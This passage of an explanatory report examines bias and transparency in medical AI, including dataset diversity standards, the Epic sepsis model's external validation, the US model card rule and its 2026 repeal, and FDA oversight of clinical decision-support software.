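Real studies have the same difficulty. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from white children. The sample had 183 Black and 878 white patients, and the interval was wider for Black children (6.3% to 14.5%) than for white children (4.6% to 7.3%). The difference in rates persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but its size remained uncertain.

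### What STANDING Together asks for

The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, are meant to make curators and developers disclose such problems. The name is short for Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability. The team drafted 30 items from a review of existing standards and a survey. It then used the Delphi method, in which participants vote and comment over several rounds while the organisers revise the text. In the first round 194 people voted, in the second 106, and in a third, on one late addition, 71. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, to consider 32 items, and they dropped three and approved the other 29.

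More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way to the STANDING Together recommendations, but the 58 include countries where people only read drafts on the website. The voters came from 25 countries. The process measured agreement and did not test whether patients are treated better when models are built according to the recommendations.

Eighteen recommendations are for curators, who should document:

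- what the dataset is: a plain summary, how to get access, its purpose and funders, where the data came from and what patients were told, how the curators chose the records, and what changed over time;
- who is in it: which groups are present or absent, how staff recorded their characteristics, and which groups are at risk of worse health for social reasons;
- what may be wrong with it: general limitations, altered data, missing data, measurement errors, exclusions and biased labels;
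- how people governed it: ethics and privacy, patient involvement, and any earlier assessments of bias.

The other eleven recommendations are for "data users", chiefly developers. A developer should pass on the dataset's documentation, show that the data suit the intended patients, and disclose any use of characteristics such as race. Before testing, it should name the groups that the software might serve badly. It should then report performance for each of these groups, with margins of error, and look for unexpected gaps. If it adjusted the model to change performance between groups, it should explain how. It should also report the data's limitations, any mismatch between the data's original purpose and the product's, and the findings of earlier assessments. Finally, it should plan how to manage the risks it has found.

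None of the 29 recommendations sets a minimum number of patients or a maximum gap in performance between groups. Anyone who can't meet a recommendation is asked to explain why. A developer could therefore follow all of them and still sell a model that works poorly for one group, as long as it reported the problem and planned for it.

### A fictional dataset

Take an invented dataset called Riverside, which covers 40,000 pneumonia admissions from 2015 to 2022. A developer wants to use it to build software that helps rural clinics decide which patients can safely go home. The model will predict transfer to intensive care within two days. The curators' documentation might include these entries:

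| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | Three city hospitals; no patients treated at home or in rural clinics |
| Groups | 30,000 white patients, 1,200 Black patients, 8,800 "other" or "unknown" |
| Recorded ethnicity | Reception staff entered it, often without asking |
| Changes over time | The hospitals switched oximeter suppliers in 2019 |
| Measurement | Oximeters may read too high on darker skin; few patients had arterial blood tests |
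| Missing data | Smoking history missing for 10% of English speakers and 35% of patients with interpreters |
| Label | Transfer depended on free beds and doctors' judgement as well as illness |

From this, the developer can identify patients with darker skin, patients who need interpreters, and rural patients as groups of concern. The developer sets aside 30% of the records for testing. If one patient in ten went to intensive care, the test set includes 900 white and 36 Black patients who did, as calculated above. The developer should report 80% and 69% with their margins of error and not describe the model as equally accurate for white and Black patients.

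Even the 69% may be too high. Doctors probably relied on oximeters when deciding whom to transfer. A Black patient with hidden low oxygen might have stayed on the ward, and the dataset would record that patient as a mild case. If the model also predicted a mild case, the test would count the prediction as correct. Adding more Riverside patients would not solve this. The developer would need arterial blood tests, or another measure of illness that doesn't depend on the oximeter.

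The data can't show how the software performs in rural clinics either. The developer might limit the first version to city hospitals, tell practitioners not to send anyone home based on an oximeter reading alone, and test the software in rural clinics before selling it there. The recommendations require such a plan but leave its contents to the developer.

### Uptake

The recommendations are voluntary, though a regulator or funder could require them. In 2021, the US, UK and Canadian regulators adopted the principle that data should represent the intended patients, and the recommendations add detail to it. The data governance article of the EU AI Act addresses some of the same issues in law.

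In *Data Fit for Health Equity*, Laws and Cockburn (2025) report that the UK and Australian device regulators and Britain's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations. They add that adoption still needs work, tools such as operating guidance are lacking, and following the recommendations in full may be expensive for health systems already short of money. Their account is candid even though Laws helped lead the original project and has reason to be optimistic.

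There is little direct evidence on whether published datasets and models follow the recommendations, but related evidence is discouraging. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review of skin examination with a magnifying device, finds that studies rarely report accuracy separately by skin type, although the recommendations call for roughly this kind of breakdown from developers. The supply of data has improved somewhat. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites newer collections from sub-Saharan Africa and India, and one that recruited contributors through web search advertisements.

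### Is there a duty to build inclusive datasets?

The argument for a duty, rather than just good advice, has four premises:

1. Software built or tested on too few members of a group can fail that group without anyone noticing.
2. Those failures can injure people, often people whose health is already worse.
3. Patients can't see or avoid the risk, while curators and developers can reduce it at reasonable cost.
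4. Anyone who exposes others to a hidden risk, and can reduce it at reasonable cost, ought to do so.

If these premises are true, curators and developers ought to include the people on whom the software will be used, or disclose who is missing and restrict its use accordingly. The margin-of-error calculation supports the first premise, and the fourth resembles the ordinary principle of negligence. Most objections concern the third, because "reasonable cost" can be interpreted in many ways.

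Recording more information about people can expose them to harm. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* acknowledges that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. It advises curators to assess the risk and, where necessary, publish totals instead of individual records. But developers can't test a model on totals, and the smallest groups, which are already the hardest to test, are also the easiest to identify. A hospital could instead run the developer's model on its own records and release only the results for each group, though even those might reveal something about people in a very small group. Sometimes the right choice is not to collect the information and to state that it wasn't collected.

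It seems unfair to ask people whom medicine has served badly to give more time and private information, perhaps for a product they'll never be able to afford. This is a strong objection to recruitment drives, but a weaker one to buying better oximeters or letting patients state their own ethnicity, which ask little of patients. A small amount of extra data is also sometimes enough. Kunwor and colleagues found that about ten labelled images per category recovered most of the attainable performance when they adapted a model already trained on dermatology images, though checking accuracy within a small group still takes many more images. The STANDING Together recommendations ask curators to report how patients took part, whether they saw the findings, and how the project respected communities' control over their own data.

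Race is a poor measure of skin colour, and its categories differ between countries. Sjoding and colleagues used it because hospital records listed race but not pigmentation. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have stopped using race in their clinical tools. For oximeters and skin images, it is better to measure skin colour directly, as the FDA's draft proposes. Developers can still use race to check a model's results, even if they leave it out of the inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed to know which patients were Black to show that Black patients were sicker than others with the same score.

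A developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves well, which is known as levelling down. If the Riverside model's sensitivity for white patients fell from 80% to 69%, the gap would disappear and no Black patient would be better off. This is a good objection to a duty of equal performance, but the argument above supports a duty to collect, test and disclose. Alderman and colleagues decline to endorse statistical methods for equalising performance because their validity is still being studied.

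A milder version of the objection is that budgets are limited, so every patient added from one group means one fewer from another. But such a swap can improve precision for a small group much more than it reduces precision for a large one. If the Riverside developer could afford to include only 936 seriously ill patients in its test and replaced 300 of the white patients with Black patients, the margin of error would grow from 2.6 points to 3.2 for white patients and shrink from 15 points to about 5 for Black patients.

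## Sepsis alerts and the US model card rule

The voluntary STANDING Together recommendations call for developers to disclose the weaknesses of their data. In January 2025 the United States began requiring disclosures of this kind for much of the predictive software in hospitals' electronic records, but it will drop the requirement on 28 December 2026. One way to judge that decision is to compare what the required documents would have contained for a widely used sepsis alert with researchers' measurements of how well the alert worked.

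Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the health records supplier, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other data. When the score passes a threshold, the software can alert staff.

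### Seven false alarms for each correct one

Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

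To count alerts, the researchers used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one. The same answer follows from three percentages that any hospital can work out for itself:

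PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ share of stays flagged = 0.33 × 0.066 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.12

A patient chosen at random had about a 7% chance of sepsis. The software's flag raised that to only 12%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to only 5%.

Staff had also spotted many of the flagged cases already. An alert is most useful for a patient with sepsis who hasn't received antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged 183 such patients, or about one in every 38 flagged stays. The study couldn't show whether an alert would have led to earlier antibiotics for those patients.

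### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, which a hospital can change by choosing a different threshold. But the threshold doesn't affect how the model ranks patients, so changing it leaves the AUROC the same. Improving the ranking would require changing the model itself. A hospital that lowered the threshold to catch more sepsis would also have had more false alarms.

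In *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), Ross reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it on patients. The company had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that relies on those orders can look accurate in a test but be of little use, because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis doesn't need the warning.

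Michigan's test of the first version was one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites earlier results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals differ, and so do testing methods. The model produces many scores during one stay. A patient-level test may compare the highest score with whether the patient ever developed sepsis, while a prediction-level test evaluates every score separately. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on the first day, then stays low until sepsis begins on the fifth. A patient-level test could count that as a success. In a prediction-level test of whether sepsis follows within 24 hours, the first-day alert is a false alarm and the low scores just before sepsis are misses. A developer and a hospital could therefore report quite different figures for the same software without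 either making a mistake.

The second version is better at ranking patients by risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions. The study also reported a low predictive value, meaning that most of the many alerts were still wrong or unnecessary. Because few patients have sepsis, a high AUROC doesn't rule out a low predictive value.

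The researchers advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients, plan how staff will handle false positives, and silence some alerts. They note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them first.

### What the HTI-1 rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic records. Developers don't have to take part, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), about three in four doctors in office practice use certified software, as does almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system. ONC can therefore influence most of the market through the programme.

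Under a 2012 requirement described in the Federal Register (2025), certified software had to give a source or bibliographic citation for its clinical advice. A citation is enough for a reminder based on a published guideline, but a doctor can learn little from one about a model trained on a million records. The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) revised the requirements to cover such models.

HTI-1 uses the term "predictive decision support interventions". Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the definition as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and produce a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". The Epic Sepsis Model qualifies, as does a simple regression model, but an alert that goes off whenever a patient's temperature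 exceeds a fixed limit does not, because it wasn't trained on data. The definition does not depend on the software's risk or purpose, as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out, so it also covers a model that predicts missed appointments.

A developer that supplied such a model as part of its certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information, which ONC called source attributes. They fall into nine groups.

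| Group | Items | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Output and funding | 4 | Who developed the model and who paid; what it produces and what type of output that is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; its role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Who was included and excluded; whether characteristics such as race, sex or age were inputs; how representative the data were; how relevant they are to the intended setting |
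| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the outside test took place, who ran it, which patients it covered and how it worked |
| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the original source; the same in outside data; any studies of the effect on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often the developer checks validity and fairness; results for each in local data |
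| Updates | 2 | How and how often it updates the model and corrects poor performance |

"Validity" here roughly means whether the output is accurate. HTI-1 did not prescribe a measure of validity or fairness, so one developer could report AUROC by race and another could report missed cases by sex. It also did not require external testing. A developer without information on external testing, or on several other items, could say that it was unavailable.

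The second duty was to manage risk. Developers had to analyse each model's risks, including whether it was reliable, fair, safe, secure and understandable, and then reduce them. They also needed policies on how they obtained and used data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that developers had to disclose their risk management publicly. From 1 January 2025, they also had to review the source attributes and risk practices and update them as necessary (Ropes & Gray, *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI*, 2023).

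### Software from anyone else

These duties applied only to models that the records developer supplied. Hospitals also use the same records software to run their own models and models from start-ups, publishers and other health systems. Certified software had to let users enter source attributes for these models, but nobody had to enter them. ONC considered requiring the software to show clearly when another party's attributes were missing but decided against it, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A doctor could therefore see full documentation for one risk score and none for another.

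*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a governance guide for academic medical centres, says that a centre that builds its own readmission model is effectively the developer and must be able to provide all 31 attributes. The advice is sensible but goes further than the rule, which is a certification rule for software companies. Because so many hospitals build their own models, the rule left a large gap.

### What a model card would have told Michigan

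Michigan tested the sepsis model before HTI-1 existed. If the rule had applied, the hospital would have been entitled to several useful facts about the model.

The hospital would have learned from the items on training data which patients Epic used and why Epic considered them relevant elsewhere. Wong and colleagues reported that Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Michigan could have asked whether its patients, or how its doctors ordered tests, differed from those at the three systems. The hospital would also have learned from the items on external validation who had tested the model elsewhere, or that Epic had nothing to report. A blank entry would have been a good reason to run the model silently for a few months before showing its alerts to staff.

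The performance items would have been less helpful. Epic's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 would have satisfied the requirement to report validity in the original data, and a buyer might well have found it reassuring. Michigan's lower figure of 0.63 was not available until Michigan calculated it. The rule did not require Epic to state how many alerts to expect at a given threshold or what share of them would be correct, which a ward manager would want to know first.

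None of the 31 items asked directly how the training data defined the outcome, either. A developer could describe the output as "risk of sepsis" without saying whether it had identified sepsis from billing codes, from doctors' orders or from laboratory results. These pick out different patients and different moments in the illness, and Epic changed its own definition when it revised the model. With the Optum algorithm, the item on output would have been more revealing, because an honest entry would have read "predicted cost". (HTI-1 would have applied to that product only if a records developer had supplied it as part of certified software.)

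So a hospital with a complete model card would still have had to test the sepsis model for itself. The card would have given the hospital reasons to test and some idea of what to look for.

### The repeal

ONC released HTI-5, the final rule removing both duties, on 26 October 2026. The rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the display of source attributes, the risk management requirement, and the duty to keep both up to date.

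The AI changes are a small part of HTI-5. The rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34. The department estimates that the whole package will save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, but we can't work out the cost of the model cards from that total.

In the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the agency says that developers will have "more time to support providers' specific technological needs". Its detailed case against model cards began with the proposal of December 2025, which the California letter quotes and answers. ONC gave four reasons there:

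- Most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with source attributes. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.
- Transparency "may not have the savings and benefits we anticipated", in words from the proposal that Healthcare Dive also quotes.
- Companies selling similar AI outside the certification programme had no such duty. Developers inside it had called this "unacceptable".
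- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

The reasons in the final rule were similar. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: the cards were little used during care, the compliance burden discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was seen as a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), from an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, adds that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost.

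The reference to other regulators offers limited reassurance because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, Nonalgorithmic describes the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal protection. That rule puts duties on hospitals and other care providers, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued in the letter that they would find it much harder to comply without information from developers.

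The complaint about unequal treatment has more merit. HTI-1 burdened one group of companies with paperwork that competitors selling comparable models didn't have to do, and it left hospitals uninformed about the competitors' models. ONC could not simply have extended the duty to everyone, because its authority over certification doesn't cover companies that never seek a certificate. Bonta replied that this was no reason to adopt a "lowest common denominator", especially when nearly every hospital uses certified products.

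Most commenters on the model card proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the electronic records developers that had to produce the cards, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement doesn't mention model cards.

### Does it matter that doctors don't read them?

ONC is probably right that few clinicians opened a model card while treating a patient. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether to call a doctor, and knowing how the developer collected its training data won't help. The nurse might use the share of alerts that are right, and could learn it in staff training or see it in the alert.

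According to Nonalgorithmic, some opponents of the repeal told ONC that the cards mainly served hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams rather than clinicians. These teams decide whether to buy a model and switch it on, where to set the threshold and when to withdraw it. They may read the card only once or twice, but at Michigan a single choice of threshold determined which of 38,455 hospital stays the model flagged. Counting how often people open the card would therefore understate the importance of that reading.

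So a committee could put the cards to good use, but it is harder to say whether committees did. In its proposal, ONC mentioned administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and said it had no public evidence that the cards had led hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test models on local data. Those actions are a much better test of the cards' value than bedside use. But the duty had applied for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and a committee that rejects a product after reading its documentation has no particular reason to announce it. We can therefore conclude very little either way from the lack of published evidence.

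Bonta's letter offered evidence of demand for transparency. In August 2022, his office began asking California hospitals about their decision tools. Many said that they relied on sellers' assurances that products were ethical and unbiased, and that sellers withheld important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether bias remained. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Later in 2025, the coalition introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

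None of this shows that the federal cards improved decisions. The California inquiry started more than two years before the duty applied, so it is mainly evidence that hospitals lacked information. The coalition's survey answers are weak evidence, because its members had joined an organisation devoted to responsible AI and almost anyone would say that transparency is important. The 36 health systems are better evidence, because using a document takes more effort than approving of one. The governance guide for academic centres also helps, since it requires source attributes when a centre considers a new clinical AI tool. At least some institutions had built the cards into their process for choosing software.

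HTI-1 required developers to build screens showing users the attributes inside the record, and much of the complaint about unread cards concerns those screens. Instead of full repeal, ONC could have dropped the screens and still required developers to publish the same information as an ordinary document. That would have removed part of the engineering cost while still giving the committees what they needed. Bonta made a related suggestion that ONC should revise the cards if providers found them hard to use.

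The agency's treatment of privacy and security is hard to reconcile with its decision on AI. It had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. They have the same problem when they ask for a model's validation results. Buyers can't easily verify whose records trained a model, yet Gayed defends the distinction on the grounds that security is hard for buyers to verify, whereas a developer's explanation of its AI is a design choice that the market can settle.

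### What hospitals must now negotiate

After 28 December, a hospital can still learn a lot about a model without the developer's help. Michigan's researchers, for example, needed the scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis. Only the developer can provide other information, and a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will have to require it in the contract.

| Question | Can the hospital answer it alone? |
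|---|---|
| How many alerts will staff get, and how many will be right? | Yes, by running the model silently on its own patients |
| How many cases does the model miss here? | Yes, if the hospital identifies cases independently of the alerts |
| Does it work for small groups of patients? | Often not, because there are too few cases |
| Whose records trained it, and how did they define the outcome? | No |
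| What did tests at other hospitals find? | Only if someone has published them |
| When and how has the developer changed the model? | It may notice a sudden change in alerts but not the reason |
| What faults have other customers reported? | No |

The row on small groups matters most to small hospitals. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year, and sepsis as common as it was at Michigan, would have about 200 cases. If the model catches a third of them, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. But if one patient in ten belongs to a particular minority, the hospital has only about 20 cases from that group, and the margin grows to roughly 21 points. The model might be catching anywhere from one in eight of those cases to more than half. The developer could get a much more precise estimate by combining results from hundreds of customers,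 but under HTI-5, certification does not require it to report them.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. A contract can also require more than HTI-1 did. It can name the threshold and require the developer to provide the exact definition of the outcome and to report sensitivity, positive predictive value and alerts per 100 stays at that threshold, separately for named groups. It can also require the developer to give notice before changing the model and to report faults found at other sites, and let the hospital switch the product off without penalty if local results fall below an agreed level.

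A large health system may get terms like these, but a rural hospital that accepts its records supplier's standard contract may get none of them. The rural hospital is also less likely to have a statistician who can test the model. Even when a hospital negotiates successfully, the results may stay confidential, so the next hospital has to ask for them again. HTI-1 gave every customer of a certified developer the same list of questions. It also made the summary of risk management public, so that researchers and patients, who have no contract with the developer, could read it.

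## FDA review of medical software

When ONC repealed the model card rule, it pointed to the FDA, which can review only software that the law defines as a medical device. In some cases a developer can keep decision support software outside that definition by explaining it well enough to the practitioners who use it.

### Devices and risk classes

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify without any hardware. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act excluded electronic patient records, software for running a health facility, wellness apps unrelated to disease, programs that only store or display certain data, and some decision support software.

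The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). All device makers must register, follow quality rules and report adverse events. A class III device also needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through a simpler procedure called 510(k).

In a 510(k) notification, the developer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For example, a company whose software marks suspected bleeds on head scans would pick an older product with the same intended use, compare the technology and test results, and argue that the differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The older product doesn't have to contain AI. If the FDA agrees, it has decided that the new software is about as safe and effective as the older product, but not whether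 patients do better when their hospital uses either one.

If nothing comparable is on sale, the developer of a low- or moderate-risk product can ask the FDA to classify it as a new type. The agency can then set special controls, which are requirements for every product of that type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a recent order that sets such controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule. The controls address false positives and algorithm failures, among other risks. The classification dates from December 2023, almost three years before the order was published.

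The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier, the list had 1,451 entries. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed an earlier version with 1,247 entries and found that 1,195 of them, or 96%, had come through the 510(k) pathway.

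None of the devices authorised by September used generative AI (The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). The FDA has asked for advice on how to regulate devices that do and received more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*).

### Four criteria for exemption

Decision support escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

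1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
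4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the full text. The first criterion keeps nearly all radiology software under review. Under the same criterion, one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that advises patients directly does not meet the third criterion.

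The fourth criterion is the only one that a developer can meet by disclosing more. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The description should let practitioners judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own, and whether performance is untested or highly variable in some groups. The output should also flag what is unknown about the particular patient, such as a missing test result.

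These recommendations cover much of the same information as the source attributes that ONC is dropping, so a developer that wants the exemption will still have a reason to record whose data it used and its test results.

Software for urgent decisions is a device even if its developer discloses the basis for its output, because the FDA thinks a practitioner without time to review that basis will tend to accept the output, a tendency called automation bias. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and sends an alert. On that reading, a sepsis alert like Epic's is a device, however good its documentation.

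### Two lists of treatments

Two examples in the guidance show how much can depend on disclosure. In both, software takes a patient's diagnosis and demographics, searches a database of clinical studies, and gives the doctor a ranked list of authorised treatments. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other treatments for depression. Neither is for urgent use, and both identify their inputs.

| What the doctor receives | Chemotherapy software | Depression software |
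|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the treatments' labelling | Yes | No |
| Status under the fourth criterion | Exempt | Device |

The chemotherapy software also shows the doctor how its developer selected the studies, how strong each one is, and why the drugs appear in that order. An oncologist who doubts the first drug on the list can look up the trial behind it and see whether the participants resembled the patient. The depression software lacks this information, so a psychiatrist using it has to trust the ranking. Its developer can either add the information or comply with device law.

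In another of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 patient records from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. A doctor can't read all those records as they could a clinical trial. The FDA considers the software a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of a patient's record it uses, how the training cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A developer could publish most of this information, but it is hard to show which variables influenced a complex model's recommendation. None of the FDA's three worked examples that pass the fourth criterion is described as a model trained on patient records.

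One weakness of the exemption as a transparency rule is that developers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. A company that concludes its software isn't a device has no reason to send the FDA a submission, so the agency may never see the explanation that justifies the exemption. Software can also meet the criterion by being intended to let practitioners review the basis for its recommendations, even if they never do. If ONC was right that few practitioners open a model card, few will read the basis for a recommendation either.

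### The changes of January 2026

The current guidance replaced a 2022 version. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 without a formal comment period and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version required a list of options, even when only one was clinically appropriate. Now, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements in such cases if the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use.

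Lawyers interpret this change differently. Cooley tells clients in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software with a single recommendation can now count as non-device software. But in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) say such software fails the third criterion. The law firm Covington also reads the change as a decision not to enforce that leaves the FDA's interpretation of the statute unchanged. This reading fits the text better, and the difference matters to developers because the FDA can resume enforcement without any change in the law. Covington adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

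The same policy now covers some risk scores. Software may estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts this risk over the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight because the decision is urgent. Software may also draft a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided it doesn't analyse the scan itself.

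The FDA's other edits changed less. It moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, which leaves the same products under review. It widened the meaning of "medical information" to include information that doctors and patients don't commonly discuss, as long as well-accepted sources support its relevance. It also told developers to put the most useful details first and avoid overloading the reader. Cooley complains that the agency still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

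### The draft guidance on AI devices

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what the FDA wants to see for software that is a medical device. The FDA issued this draft on 7 January, the same day as the draft on pulse oximeters.

Developers should describe where their training and test data came from, when and at which sites the data were collected, who the patients were, and how experts established the correct answer for each case. They should also explain how these patients represent those on whom hospitals will use the device. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The FDA gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. A model can learn to recognise the ruler instead of the melanoma,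 and a test on photographs from the same clinic would not reveal the mistake.

Developers should report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. Every estimate should have a confidence interval, and if users can choose between thresholds, developers should repeat the subgroup analysis at each one. This is more specific than HTI-1, which let developers choose any measure of fairness.

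The draft is less demanding about sample size. Unless the developer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the study needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients from it, not enough to support a firm conclusion. The confidence interval for a small group can be very wide, as in the Riverside example, but a buyer would at least see it. The draft doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is too large.

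Developers should explain in the labelling that the device contains AI, what its inputs and outputs mean, how they tested it, how well it performed in important subgroups, and what its known limitations are. If few patients in the training data had a rare form of a disease, for instance, users should know this when the software suggests that diagnosis. Where a hospital can change the threshold, practitioners should be able to see the current one. The FDA suggests a model card as a convenient format but doesn't require one.

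Monitoring is the weakest part of FDA review. The draft describes a good plan for tracking changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, correcting problems promptly, and telling users about the results. But the FDA says it generally doesn't require such a plan for 510(k) products, which include nearly all AI devices. Developers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may not cause any that people trace to the software. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after sale.

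The guidance, which would not be binding even if finalized, still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on 7 April 2025, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority B-list. That fiscal year ended in September 2026, and Taylor reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Planned changes

Device law is designed for products that stay much the same after authorisation, but developers expect to retrain their models. Since 2022, a developer has been able to include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, stating which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new brand of scanner and specify the accuracy the new version must reach. If the change follows the plan, the company can release the new version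 without another submission.

According to FDA records, the agency issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites a version from August 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included such a plan. A hospital that tested the original version of a device on its own patients would need to know when the developer updates the device under such a plan, because the hospital's results may no longer apply.

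### What public summaries disclose

When the FDA authorises a device, the public can usually read only a summary of the evidence. Several research teams have tallied the contents of these summaries.

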